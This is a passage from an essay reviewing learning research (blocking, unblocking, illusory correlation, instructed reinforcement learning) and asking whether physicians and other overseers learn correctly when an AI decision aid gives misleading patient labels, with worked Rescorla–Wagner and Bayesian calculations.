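The physicians' task would have made the reasoning harder. Each patient either recovered or didn't, so a second cause couldn't make a recovery any stronger. It could only change the proportion of patients who recovered, and the physicians had to keep track of those proportions to reason correctly.

Attention and reasoning could easily both affect the same person, but they suggest different remedies. Someone who has stopped looking at a cue needs a reason to look again. If they have instead reasoned that the cue doesn't matter, they need to see cases that could prove that reasoning wrong.

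### Fifteen failures to find blocking

For decades textbooks treated blocking as one of the most secure findings about learning. Researchers had reported it in humans, rats, rabbits, honey bees and snails. Then *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reported 15 experiments on mice and rats in Belgium and California, none of which produced blocking. The team had expected to find it, since some members had done so before, and only wanted a reliable procedure for studying it further.

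In every experiment, one group learned that cue A came before food or a shock, while the control group learned the same about a different cue, B. Both groups then received A together with a new cue, X. Blocking would have made the first group respond less to X than the control group did, but none of the 15 differences was statistically significant. Across all the experiments, the data were about eight times as probable without blocking as with it.

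The last experiment copied a published study as exactly as possible, with 60 rats and a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect of the size originally reported. But the control rats hardly responded to X either, so there was very little learning for A to block. Two of the mouse experiments had the same problem. Leaving out all three experiments barely changed the overall result.

Soto, in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* (2017), replied that most of the failures were to be expected. In ten of the 15 experiments, A and X were both sounds. Several newer theories predict weaker blocking between similar cues, because animals tend to treat them as a single whole, so that what they know about A carries over poorly to A with X, or because the two cues become hard to tell apart. Three more experiments were spoiled by the lack of learning in the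 control group, so Soto counted only two real surprises, both in mice.

Maes, Krypotos and colleagues objected in a rejoinder, *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, that many published studies had found blocking with two similar cues, and that the theories would predict no effect at all only under extreme assumptions that nobody had made in advance. They also estimated that each of the ten experiments had at least a 70% chance of finding an effect as large as those in similar published work. If so, the chance of all ten missing it was at most about six in a million.

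That figure is probably too small, because the 70% estimates came from published studies, and journals tend to publish the studies with the largest effects. If the true chance of success were only 30% each time, ten straight failures would still happen only about 3% of the time, and the published literature would have made blocking look much stronger than it is.

Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, also objected that Maes and colleagues averaged over as many as ten test trials, whereas Kamin had used only the first. Animals stop responding to a signal once shocks or food no longer follow it, so averaging could have hidden an early difference between the groups. This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't fit all the data. In the last six experiments, even the first response to X was not significantly weaker than the animals' response to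 A at the end of training. Except in the final experiment, where responses were weak, the animals seem to have learned about X quite well.

Seraganian makes a stronger point about how noticeable the cues were. In the first mouse experiment, X was a pulsing tone, and both groups feared it intensely. In the next two, it was a flashing light, and neither group feared it. The tones may have overshadowed the lights, whatever the mice had learned beforehand.

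The evidence from people is also uneven. Blocking was clear among the 17 participants in the ketamine paper but tiny among the 200 in the teleological-thinking paper. In the latter, the average allergy estimate was 0.55 for blocked foods and 0.61 for comparison foods, a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* (2025) found no blocking when healthy adults learned to navigate a virtual water maze. Maes and colleagues also list earlier papers containing hints that the effect was unreliable, including one by Miguel Vadillo and Helena Matute, who later worked on the experiments with wrong medical labels.

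Blocking is almost certainly real, since many laboratories have found it, but nobody can reliably predict which tasks will produce it. Collins and colleagues, for example, found blocking between human advisers, but not when advice and other cues appeared together. So we can't safely assume that an AI label will block learning about a drug just because a noise blocked learning about a light.

### Surprises and second thoughts

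Kamin found that a surprising change in the outcome could largely prevent blocking, an effect psychologists call unblocking. One group of rats learned that the noise meant a mild shock of 1 milliampere. When Kamin added the light, he raised the shock to 4 milliamperes. These rats did learn about the light, with a ratio of 0.14 against 0.45 for the usual blocking group. Rats that received 4 milliamperes from the start had a ratio of 0.36, so the stronger shock alone wasn't the reason.

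The Rescorla–Wagner rule easily explains this result. If the stronger shock doubles λ to 2, cue A's strength of 0.97 leaves an error of 1.03. B's share of that error is about 0.51, slightly more than B would have gained from the original shock if A had not been trained first.

Another of Kamin's experiments is harder for the rule to explain. The original shock stayed the same, but during the joint trials a second, unexpected shock came five seconds after it. The rats again learned about the light. The second shock didn't seem to help by making the outcome stronger, because rats that received it from the beginning learned no faster than usual. Kamin suggested that the surprise made the rats look back over what had just happened, but he admitted that it might instead have made them more alert on the following trials.

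A wrong label should also produce surprises, unlike the first cue in ordinary blocking, which keeps predicting correctly. Suppose a physician expects 90% of treated "highly sensitive" patients and 50% of treated "lowly sensitive" ones to recover, when the true figure is 70% for both. Every group of outcomes will tend to bring the two expectations closer together. If the physician treats as many patients with each label as the average physician did with the working drug, the rule predicts that the 40-point gap in expectations would almost disappear at a learning rate of 0.3, while about 13 points would remain at a rate of 0.05.

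Slow learning could therefore account for much of the 18.5-point gap in the physicians' ratings of that drug without any competition between cues. Learning that slowly can be reasonable when outcomes depend partly on chance, since someone who learned much faster would be swayed by lucky recoveries. Cue competition better explains a different failure, in which physicians believe that the label and the drug account for the recoveries and so never learn how many patients get better by themselves.

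People can also change their minds about an absent cue when they later learn more about another, as Kruschke and Blair describe in *Retrospective Revaluation in Human Associative Learning* (1998). In backward blocking, A and B first appear together before an outcome, then A produces the outcome alone, and people give B less credit. Shanks showed this in 1985 with the tank game, by letting players see the mines work alone only after they had fired their shells. Conversely, if A later appears alone and nothing follows, people may decide that B was responsible.

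The original Rescorla–Wagner rule can't produce either result, because it updates only the strengths of cues that are present. In 1994, Linda Van Hamme and Edward Wasserman proposed fixing this by giving absent cues a negative learning rate. Suppose A and B each have an associative strength of 0.5 after joint training, and A then appears repeatedly with no outcome. A's strength falls towards zero. If B's learning rate while absent is −0.1, each negative error raises B's strength, which ends at about 0.67.

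Torresan and Baltieri (2024), in *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition*, note that such repairs move a long way from the original idea of simple associations. A person with a mental model of causes and effects would naturally revise the earlier judgement, but would still need the right evidence. For an overseer, that means cases where the label is present but the outcome it predicts does not occur. Some feedback designs deliberately provide such cases.

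After Kamin's rats had four noise trials, 12 presentations of the noise without a shock removed most of the blocking, but only if they came before the light was introduced. When the same 12 presentations came after the joint trials, the rats still showed no fear of the light. Aaron Blaisdell, Lisa Gunther and Ralph Miller reported in 1999 that a far larger number of such presentations did restore responding to a blocked cue. If that is right, the rats had learned about the blocked cue during the original training but had not acted on it.

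## Does advice or an AI label block other cues?

Kamin's rats had to learn from experience what the noise predicted, but a physician who reads "highly sensitive" immediately knows what the label is supposed to mean. In that respect, an AI label is more like advice. Collins and colleagues tested in three studies whether advice competes with other cues the way noises and lights do.

### Stock tips, symptoms and political opinions

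In the first study, 45 psychology students tried to pick the better of two stocks using conflicting tips from fictitious advisers, and learned after each choice whether they had been right. They practised until they knew that one adviser, A, was always right. A new adviser, B, then always gave the same correct tip as A. On other trials, two other new advisers, C and D, gave the correct tip together, so B, C and D had equally good records. When B later contradicted C or D, the students sided against B 66% of the time (50% would have meant no preference). A's tips had already given them the answer, so they had learned less about B.

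Something similar happens when people judge generosity. In *Associative Learning of Social Value in Dynamic Groups*, participants first learned that one person shared money generously. When that person then made generous decisions jointly with a partner, participants did not come to value the partner.

In their second study, Collins and colleagues combined advice with things people could observe directly. They asked 117 students to diagnose invented diseases from symptoms and from the diagnoses of supposed earlier participants. For some students, a symptom they already understood appeared with a new adviser whose diagnosis matched it. For others, an adviser they already trusted appeared with a new symptom. Neither the familiar symptom nor the trusted adviser blocked learning about the new cue.

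In the disease task, students had to learn what each symptom meant but only whether each adviser was reliable. The third study removed that difference. Seventy-seven students guessed whether people were Republicans or Democrats from their political opinions and from advisers' guesses. Both could mislead, so the students had to learn which opinions and which advisers to trust, and again there was no blocking.

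All three studies also tested highlighting, the extra attention people give to a cue that changes the meaning of one they already know. The table shows the results on one scale, where 50% means no effect. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Study | Participants | Cues | Choices showing blocking | Choices showing highlighting |
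|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 45 | Advisers only | 66% (56–76%) | 79% |
| Diseases | 117 | Advisers and symptoms | 48% (41–54%) | 85% |
| Politics | 77 | Advisers and opinions | 51% (45–57%) | 84% |

In both mixed studies, the students gave more weight to the source they had known longest than to an equally accurate newer one, so a simple failure to learn does not explain the results.

Collins and colleagues think the students treated agreement between different kinds of source as corroboration. A second stock adviser who repeats the first adds little, but a symptom that fits an adviser's diagnosis seems to confirm it. They compare this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, in which a whole group gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. One ally who gave the right answer greatly reduced the pressure to conform, even though the ally only told participants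 what they could already see.

The explanation is plausible, but none of the studies tested it by comparing matched and mixed sources within the same task. The stock study differed from the others in its subject and in how many advisers appeared at once, and either difference could have affected the results. Kruschke's group had regularly found blocking in tasks that closely resembled the disease study but used only symptoms, which supports the explanation.

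The samples were also small once divided by direction. Only 37 students in the politics study faced the case more relevant to an overseer, in which a trusted adviser could block something observable. They showed blocking in 47% of choices (confidence interval 38% to 56%). An effect as large as the one between stock advisers is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Most students would already have known which party favours small government, so the adviser had less to block than with an unfamiliar symptom.

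It is harder to know whether the result carries over to AI. The advisers were supposedly people, and each one the students came to trust had been right every time. Collins and colleagues cite evidence that the brain uses partly different areas to handle information from a person and information generated by a computer. If an overseer regards an AI label as a second opinion, a matching symptom should count as corroboration. But a label displayed in a column of laboratory results might seem like another reading, and blocking could return. A second AI tool that usually agrees with a trusted first one looks even more like the stock advisers, and its users might learn little about how good it is.

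There is some direct evidence that words can block learning. In two experiments in *Blocking of associative learning by explicit descriptions* (2025), people judged whether coloured shapes caused a reward. Telling them what one shape was worth reduced what they later learned from experience about another shape, much as discovering the first shape's value themselves would have. The effect was stronger in people who had already practised with single shapes and combinations. *Associative Learning in a Conspiratorial Frame* used a similar method with causes of illness. Participants gave the combination containing the described cause an average illness rating of 87.4 in its first two trials, far above the middle of the scale. This suggests that an instructed cue can begin to compete with other cues almost immediately.

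### When the outcomes contradict the label

Blocking requires a cue that keeps predicting correctly. In the shape experiments, the description matched what happened next, and the trusted stock adviser was still right after the newcomer arrived. The labels in the physicians' task did not predict the outcomes at all, so the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts a different result.

Take again the physician who expects 90% of treated patients to recover under one label and 50% under the other, when the true figure is 70% for both. On average, each treated patient closes a fraction α, the label's learning rate, of the distance between the expectation and 70%. If the physician treats n patients with each label, the gap between the two expectations becomes:

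gap after n patients per label = starting gap × (1 − α)ⁿ

What the physician learns about the drug itself applies to both labels, so on average it doesn't affect the gap. Chance could still give one physician a larger gap than another, but these differences should roughly cancel out across a hundred physicians.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and thirty treated patients per label, only about 4% of the gap would remain (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so 40 points would shrink to less than two. Simple cue competition therefore predicts that the physicians would recover from the wrong labels. But their ratings still differed by about 20 points, so something else must have maintained the difference.

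Slow learning is the simplest possible explanation. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) estimated how quickly people revise their opinion of an automated aid. They reanalysed data from 240 students who had classified ships on a map with help from automated recommendations. After each ship, the students saw the correct answer and estimated the probability that the next recommendation would be right. The researchers compared eight explanations of how these estimates changed, including one in which people never learned.

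The explanation that fitted best overall is that people keep two estimates, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. They normally rely on the slow estimate and switch to the fast one when the two differ by more than some threshold. Across eight groups of students, the average slow learning rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, and the average fast rate from 0.11 to 0.44. The table applies some of these values to the physicians' task.

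| Learning rate | Share of the gap left after 30 treated patients per label | What remains of a 40-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 2 points |
| 0.04 | 29% | 12 points |
| 0.02 | 55% | 22 points |
| 0.01 | 74% | 30 points |

A physician who learned at the slow rates would still see a difference of 12 to 30 points between the labels, and the gaps in the physicians' actual ratings fall within that range. The fast estimate might not help much, because the average threshold for switching was about 0.3 in seven of the eight groups, and expecting 90% when the truth is 70% is an error of only 0.2. A few failures in a row could trigger the switch, but a moderately wrong label often would not.

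This match is suggestive, but it depends on a starting gap of 40 points, which nobody measured. People may discount what they are told. In one of the ship experiments, students were told that the automation had been 90% reliable in the past, but their fitted starting estimates averaged between 77% and 84%. If physicians discounted the AI's labels similarly, their starting gap would have been smaller and their learning even slower.

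The ship task also made learning easier because students could see after every case whether the automation had been right. A physician sees only whether the patient recovered, which never shows whether the label was correct. However, the students varied widely in how they learned, so an average learning rate may describe few of them well.

Lost attention is another possible explanation, and its long-term effect would be different. Suppose the label's learning rate starts at 0.1 but falls by a tenth with every treated patient, because the physician looks less and less closely at how each label's patients are doing. About 37% of the original gap would remain after thirty patients per label, and more patients would barely help, since the gap would never fall below about 36%. With a constant learning rate of 0.02, the gap would keep shrinking and would reach 9% after 120 patients per label.

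A longer version of the task could therefore help distinguish the two. But inattention can preserve a false belief only if people keep using the label after they stop learning about it. In some theories of attention, including Kruschke's, ignoring a cue also reduces its influence on decisions. A physician who had stopped noticing the labels in that sense should have started treating both groups alike, but the average physician clearly kept treating them differently.

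People may also learn what the outcomes show but disregard it when someone asks for a judgement. Schmidt and De Houwer studied incidental learning, which happens while people are busy with another task. They found no blocking or overshadowing until they explicitly told participants to learn which cues went with which responses. They concluded that people had learned about the weaker cues but ignored them when making deliberate decisions. This might help explain why the physicians gave the useless drug to fewer patients than the working one but rated the two drugs almost equally.

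Highlighting suggests that a wrong label might be easier to correct if a new cue appears whenever the label is wrong. In all three studies by Collins and colleagues, people paid close attention to a new cue that appeared whenever a familiar source was wrong. If an AI's labels failed only for patients with a visible rash, overseers might soon learn to watch for the rash. The physicians had no such cue, because nothing distinguished the patients for whom the label was misleading.

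### Patients who recover anyway

The physicians' other mistake was to believe that a useless drug worked, when 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Cue competition could do more harm here because most "highly sensitive" patients took the drug and most of them got better, so the outcomes did not contradict the idea that it was helping them.

Learning theories often treat the background as a cue. This is everything that stays the same from one patient to the next, such as the illness and the passage of time. In the useless-drug version of the task, people should attribute all the recoveries to the background. But it is easy to overlook, and a prominent label could overshadow it.

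The Rescorla–Wagner rule shows how this might happen. This example covers only the thirty "highly sensitive" patients and assumes the physician treats 24 of them, which is close to the average. The physician begins with no expectations and has a learning rate of 0.05 for both the background and the drug. The label can either act as a separate cue with a learning rate of 0.2 or make treatment itself more noticeable, which raises the drug's learning rate for these patients from 0.05 to 0.2. The table shows the average strengths after thirty patients, in percentage points of expected recovery.

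| Role of the label | Background | Label | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 41 | – | 28 |
| Separate cue | 13 | 51 | 8 |
| Makes treatment more noticeable | 27 | – | 45 |
| Correct answer | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The label weakens learning about the background in both cases, but its effect on learning about the drug depends on its role. If the label acts as a separate cue, the physician gives it credit that would otherwise have gone to the drug, and ends up with a smaller causal illusion than without a label. If the label draws attention to the treatment, the illusion grows from 28 points to 45. The exact figures depend on the assumed learning rates. With enough patients, the drug's strength would fall to zero in every version.

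The instructions probably led physicians toward the more harmful reading. They described the label as a forecast of how likely patients were to improve with the drug, and gave no reason to think that "highly sensitive" patients would recover more often without it. But this is a guess about how physicians understood the label, and the published ratings can't confirm it without estimates of how many patients would have recovered untreated.

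The lack of an unlabelled group is an even bigger obstacle. *Category Relevance Attenuates Overshadowing in Human Predictive Learning* (Alcalá, Prados and Urcelay, 2023) describes cue competition as a loss of learning relative to a condition without the additional cues. If the label overshadows the background, physicians who work without labels should give higher and more accurate estimates of how many untreated patients recover. Fixing in advance which patients receive the drug would help, since the two groups might otherwise make different treatment decisions and see different evidence.

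### The lack of direct tests

As of early December 2026, no published study since 2020 appears to have directly tested whether an automated aid blocks or overshadows learning about other cues. Several experiments come close, mostly in medicine and navigation. They find that people learn less or learn the wrong thing when an aid guides them, but they can't show that cue competition is the cause.

In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) asked 86 medical students to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue. Each image contained cells of two colours, and the students had to decide which colour was more common. Half of them worked with a simulated AI that correctly classified 50 of the first 60 images but was always wrong on one type of difficult case. The rest worked alone. The AI group made more errors on that type, and continued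 to do so when they later classified new images without help.

Unlike the physician experiments, this study had an unaided group, and it suggests that people can keep making an AI's systematic error after the AI is gone. But the students never saw the correct answers after the initial training, so they had no outcome feedback to correct their errors. They also knew the diagnostic rule from the start. The AI may have taught them to see a slightly paler sample as a dark one, or to apply the rule differently, without stopping them from learning about any new cue. A blocking experiment would need to introduce a useful feature that students didn't know, show them the correct diagnosis after each case, and then turn off the AI and test what they had learned about that feature.

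Navigation aids raise a similar problem. In *Assessing the Effect of a Visual Navigational System on Route-Learning*, ten people drove a route using a GPS display and eleven followed brief spoken directions from the experimenter. When they later had to find their own way, the GPS group took the correct action at 71% of intersections and the spoken-directions group at 84%. This looks like overshadowing, since the display showed drivers where to turn and they learned less about the road. But drivers looking at a screen may simply see less of the road, whether or not it shows them where to turn.

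Other research supports that simpler explanation. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* cites an experiment by Aaron Gardony and colleagues in which a navigation aid impaired people's memory by dividing their attention. The aid gave only the distance and direction of the destination, so people still had to choose their turns. In *Rethinking GPS navigation*, Clemenson, Maselli and colleagues (2021) found that people given turn-by-turn instructions knew their surroundings poorly, and attributed this to travelling passively. They propose replacing the instructions with a sound that seems to come from the destination, leaving people to work out the route.

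Researchers could separate distraction from overshadowing by giving one group of drivers a display that demands as much attention as the GPS but doesn't show the correct turns. If this group remembered the route as badly as the GPS group, distraction would be enough to explain the result. If they remembered it better, the GPS's accuracy would itself have reduced what drivers learned from landmarks, as overshadowing predicts.

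Tests like these are rare partly because most experiments on people working with AI don't show participants how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of AI-assisted decisions, only six of which provided outcome feedback. In the other 118, participants could learn to follow or ignore the AI, but couldn't learn from outcomes whether it was right.

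## Do labels change how people read the outcomes?

If cues simply competed, the physicians should have lost most of their belief in the labels, because the outcomes kept contradicting it. Slow learning could explain why they didn't, or the labels may have changed how they interpreted each outcome. A physician who expects the drug to work for "highly sensitive" patients may credit the drug when one recovers and blame bad luck when one doesn't. For the other group, the physician may attribute recoveries to luck and take failures as evidence that the drug doesn't work. The physician could then stay convinced that the groups differ even if both recover equally often.

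Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied whether prior information changes how people read outcomes, first with diagnostic tests and later by giving people a false hint before they learned by trial and error. None of the experiments used AI labels.

### Drawings, inkblots and handwriting

In the Draw-a-Person test, a patient draws a man, a woman and themselves, and a clinician infers personality traits from the drawings. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes how Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinical psychologists in 1967 which drawing features went with which traits. Of those who answered, 91% said that people who draw unusual eyes tend to be suspicious, and 82% linked a large head with intelligence. Many earlier studies had found no such links.

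The Chapmans then showed students a set of drawings, each with statements about the person who had supposedly made it. They paired the drawings and statements so that no feature of the drawings went with any particular trait. The students still reported the links the clinicians believed in, including the one between eyes and suspicion. Two years later the Chapmans got the same result with the Rorschach inkblot test. Clinicians and students both thought certain answers indicated homosexuality, which psychiatrists then classed as a disorder, although the students' materials contained no such link.

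Psychologists call this an illusory correlation, which means seeing a link that is absent from the data or weaker than it seems. The Chapmans' students seem to have found what the words and pictures led them to expect, but an illusory correlation can also arise without prior expectations, from how often things occur.

Training doesn't necessarily help. Dowling and Graham tested this in 1976 with the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that sorts answers into ten scales with names such as "Depression". They paired scale names with descriptions of behaviour so that no description went with one scale more than another. Undergraduates saw nonexistent links for six of the ten descriptions, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw them for nine.

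In those studies the data contained no link. King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, also tested data with a link opposite to the expected one. Graphologists claim to read personality from handwriting, and associate features such as large writing with traits such as egotism. Participants who knew nothing about graphology studied 40 handwriting samples, each with an invented personality profile. For some participants, large writing correlated almost perfectly with egotism (0.98), while for others it correlated just as strongly with modesty. Even after King and Koehler allowed for the true correlations, people's judgements leaned towards the graphologists' claims. The participants may well have noticed the reversal, but they found the evidence less persuasive when it contradicted what the words suggested.

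An AI label makes that suggestion openly. "Highly sensitive to the treatment" names the very link that the outcomes ought to test.

The drawings left more room for interpretation than the outcomes in the drug task, though. King and Koehler list several ways an expectation might distort a judgement. It can affect which links people look for, how they interpret ambiguous details, how much weight they give to cases that fit, and which cases they remember. Someone looking at a drawing has to decide whether the eyes are unusual, whereas a patient in the drug task either recovered or didn't. The label could affect how a physician explained, weighed or remembered a recovery, but not whether the physician saw one.

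In a 1989 experiment, Andrew Tomarken, Susan Mineka and Michael Cook found that expectations can distort judgements even when the outcomes are that clear. They showed women slides of snakes or spiders, mushrooms and flowers, and followed each slide with a tone, an electric shock or nothing. Each outcome was equally common after every kind of slide, but women with a strong fear of snakes or spiders overestimated how often the shock had followed the pictures they feared. Nobody is likely to mistake a shock for a tone, so the distortion must have come later, when the women weighed or remembered the outcomes. But fear is a much stronger influence than a line of text from an AI, and the physicians had no such feelings about an invented drug.

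### Learning after a false hint

The expectations in these studies came from everyday life, so it is hard to know how strong they were. Doll, Jacobs and colleagues avoided this problem in *Instructional control of reinforcement learning* (2009) by creating the expectation themselves. They gave people a false instruction about one option, then let them learn about all the options from feedback.

In *Experiential reward learning outweighs instruction prior to adulthood*, Decker, Lourenco and colleagues (2015) turned this task, the instructed probabilistic selection task, into a game for children and adults. Players help a hungry mouse find cheese behind one of two coloured mouseholes, and see after each choice whether they were right. Each of three pairs of holes appears 60 times. In one pair, the cheese is behind the better hole 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. In each of the other two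 pairs, the split is 70% and 30%. Before the game starts, players see an on-screen recommendation for one of the 30% holes, described as having "a good chance of containing cheese".

After training, players choose between the six holes in every possible combination, this time without feedback. The most revealing choice is between the two 30% holes, only one of which came with a recommendation. A player who had learned only from experience would pick each about half the time.

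| Group | Participants | Chose the recommended hole over the equally poor one | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children (6–12) | 30 | 61% | 50–72% |
| Adolescents (13–17) | 31 | 54% | 42–65% |
| Adults (18–34) | 26 | 81% | 71–92% |

The adults responded to the feedback during training. Like the other two groups, they began by following the hint and gradually moved to the better hole in that pair. Yet they still preferred the recommended hole to one that was exactly as bad. The physicians may have shown a similar pattern, since their treatment decisions also reflected the outcomes better than their ratings did.

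Decker and colleagues suggest that the adults were more easily misled because the brain regions that handle rules and rewards are better connected in adulthood, though they did not measure brain activity.

More practice doesn't seem to solve the problem. *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning* (Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill, 2018) used Japanese characters instead of mouseholes and gave 103 adults 80 training trials with the misleading pair. The participants improved from one block of trials to the next, but across training overall they still chose the better character less than half the time. In the final test, the odds that they would prefer the recommended character to an equally poor one were almost five to one.

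The strength of the effect also varied between people. *Dopaminergic genes predict individual differences in susceptibility to confirmation bias* (2011) linked this variation to genes that affect dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from rewards. Tardiff and colleagues only partly reproduced the result for the best-known of these genes. Their most extreme genetic group always chose the recommended character over its equal, but the group had only seven people, so I would not rely much on this finding.

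These experiments may make the false statement unusually hard to set aside. In *Confirmation Bias in the Course of Instructed Reinforcement Learning in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders*, Frydecka, Piotrowski and colleagues (2022) repeated the instructions until participants could pick out the recommended symbol, and only then let them begin. The false hint swayed 120 healthy people and 102 patients about equally. But anyone who has to pass a test on a statement might reasonably conclude that it matters. The mouse game had a similar quiz.

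### A stubborn starting point or a biased reading?

A false hint could survive feedback for two quite different reasons. One is that people treat the hint as evidence they already have, which each new outcome then wears down. Suppose a physician expects 40% of treated patients to recover, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from ten earlier patients. After each new patient, the physician's estimate Q changes as follows:

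new Q = Q + (r − Q) / (N + 1)

Here r is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not, and N is the ten imaginary patients plus any real ones treated so far. If 12 of the first 17 real patients recover, the estimate rises to 16/27, or 59%. If the starting belief had counted as a hundred imaginary patients, the estimate would have risen to only 44%. Enough outcomes will always outweigh the starting belief, but this can take a long time if the belief is firm.

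The other reason is that people give more weight to outcomes that fit the hint:

outcome fits the hint: new Q = Q + α × b × (r − Q)

outcome contradicts the hint: new Q = Q + (α / b) × (r − Q)

In these equations, α is the ordinary learning rate and b is a bias factor. The hint has no effect on learning when b is 1, but when b is larger, confirming outcomes move the estimate more than usual and contradicting ones move it less. Doll and colleagues found that a model of this kind described people's choices best. In Scientific American's *Refuse to learn from experience?*, Doll said the instruction "biases what people learn about the contingencies they are actually experiencing".

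Decker and colleagues reached the same conclusion for adults, whose median bias factor was 3.31. A confirming outcome therefore counted about eleven times as much as an equally surprising contradicting one (3.31² ≈ 11). The rule without any bias fitted children and adolescents better.

Unlike a stubborn starting point, a biased reading never corrects itself. If an outcome occurs with true probability p and the hint says that it is likely, the estimate settles on average at:

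b²p / (b²p + 1 − p)

To an adult with the median bias, a recommended mousehole that gave a reward 30% of the time would eventually seem to give one 82% of the time.

The table applies both rules to the earlier example of a physician who expects 90% and 50% of treated patients to recover under the two labels, when the true rate is 70% for both. The first rule gives each belief the weight of ten patients. The second uses a learning rate of 0.1 and a bias factor of 1.25.

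| Treated patients per label | Gap left by a stubborn starting point | Gap left by a biased reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 points | 26 points |
| 30 | 10 points | 19 points |
| 120 | 3 points | 19 points |

A factor of 1.25 is far weaker than the bias in the mouse game, but it would keep the gap close to the 18.5 points in the physicians' ratings of the working drug. This doesn't show that the physicians were biased, because a starting belief as strong as evidence from about 26 patients would leave the same gap after thirty patients. Ratings collected only once, at the end, can't distinguish between the two explanations. Ratings of effectiveness are also not quite the same as expected recovery rates.

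It is also not settled that hints distort learning at all. Tardiff and colleagues compared four models, including one with biased updating. In the model that fitted best, people learn the true value of the recommended character but add a fixed bonus to it whenever they choose, so they switch to the alternative only when its value exceeds that total. This model clearly fitted best in the final test, although the evidence from the training trials was less decisive. None of the four models gave the recommended character a higher starting value, so the experiment did not test the stubborn starting point.

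Habit makes the models harder to tell apart, because someone who keeps repeating a choice can look like someone who discounts its failures. Brain research hasn't resolved this either. In *Characterizing the mechanisms of instructed reinforcement learning with fMRI pattern-similarity analysis*, Prentis, Tardiff and Thompson-Schill describe conflicting proposals that instructions bias, weaken or override the brain's learning signals.

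An overseer who reads outcomes in a biased way will keep misjudging the label no matter how many cases they see. But if an overseer has learned the truth and still favors the label, asking the question in a different way might reveal what they know.

### How much trust in the label is reasonable?

This assumes that the physicians made a mistake. They could answer that the AI's classification was probably based on far more patients than the few they treated, and that it is sensible to keep trusting a good source after a few surprises. Whether this defence works depends on how much the outcomes should have changed their minds.

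Suppose the label "lowly sensitive" implies that 40% of treated patients will recover, when the truth is 70%. A recovery is then 1.75 times as probable if the label is wrong (0.7/0.4), and a failure is half as probable (0.3/0.6). Each recovery therefore multiplies the odds against the label by 1.75, and each failure halves them. The average physician gave the working drug to 16.7 "lowly sensitive" patients. If exactly 70% of them recovered, that makes 11.7 recoveries and 5 failures:

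odds against the label = 1.75^11.7 × 0.5^5 ≈ 22 to 1

A physician who began 95% sure of the label had odds of 19 to 1 in its favour. The outcomes change the odds to 19 to 22, so the physician's confidence should fall to about 47%.

The answer changes a great deal with the two assumptions.

| Recovery rate implied by the label | Odds against the label | Final confidence, starting at 80% | Starting at 95% | Starting at 99% |
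|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 288 to 1 | 1% | 6% | 26% |
| 40% | 22 to 1 | 16% | 47% | 82% |
| 50% | 4 to 1 | 50% | 83% | 96% |
| 60% | 1.4 to 1 | 74% | 93% | 99% |

If the label implies only a modest difference, almost any physician who trusted it at the start can reasonably go on trusting it, because seventeen patients are too few to distinguish 60% from 70%. If the label implies 30%, even a physician who was nearly certain of it should stop trusting it. Between these cases, whether to keep trusting the label depends on how much the physician trusted it at the start, and 99% seems too high for an AI whose accuracy nobody has described. A physician who started at 80% should have ended up doubting a label that implied 40%.

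The strength of the evidence also depends on luck and memory. Ten recoveries among 17 patients would have been evidence of only 2 to 1 against a label that implied a 40% recovery rate, while fourteen would have been evidence of 316 to 1. The physicians saw sixty patients in random order, and one who took in only half of the relevant outcomes would have had evidence of less than 5 to 1. A physician who started out 95% sure of the label should then still be about 80% sure, so forgetting can protect a wrong belief even when people read the outcomes without bias.

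However, the calculation leaves out the "highly sensitive" patients. If the label also implied that 90% of them would recover with treatment, the outcomes of the roughly 27 whom the average physician treated would add odds of about 61 to 1 against the label. Together with the evidence from the other group, this would cut a starting confidence of 95% to about 1%. This doesn't apply to a physician who took "highly sensitive" to mean a recovery rate of about 70%, because those patients recovered at the expected rate.

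Treating the label as either right or worthless is also a little artificial. A physician might be certain that "lowly sensitive" patients do worse but not know by how much. Suppose this physician knows that 70% of treated "highly sensitive" patients recover, and at first considers every lower rate equally likely for the others. After seeing 12 of 17 "lowly sensitive" patients recover, the physician should expect a recovery rate of about 61% for that group. Even a physician certain of the label's direction would then be justified in expecting a gap of only nine points, about half the gap in the physicians' ratings of the working drug. More definite initial expectations could justify a larger gap.

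The defence is much weaker for the useless drug. A physician might believe that treatment raises the recovery rate from 40% to 70%. Treated patients' outcomes would match this belief, so only untreated patients could show that it was wrong. The average physician left about 25 patients untreated, across both labels, and 70% of untreated patients recovered. Those outcomes are over 100 times more likely if the drug is useless than if the belief is true, which is enough to reduce a starting confidence of 95% to about 15%. The physicians also had less reason to start out that confident, because the instructions told them that nobody had yet proved the drug effective.

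Vinas and colleagues concede that their results cannot completely distinguish cognitive bias from adaptive behaviour, because physicians who knew nothing else about the disease or the drug could reasonably defer to a decision-support system. They argue that deference might explain the treatment decisions, but the effectiveness ratings should still have followed the recovery rates.

That reply is convincing for the useless drug but less so for the working drug, because a physician with good reason to trust the label should let it influence the rating as well as the decision. Answers to the reliability question give weak evidence of how much the physicians trusted the label. Someone who was 47% sure of it would probably have called the classification "neutral", the middle answer, but the physicians' average fell between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". They seem to have finished with more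 trust than the 40% example allows, though no more than some other rows in the table allow.

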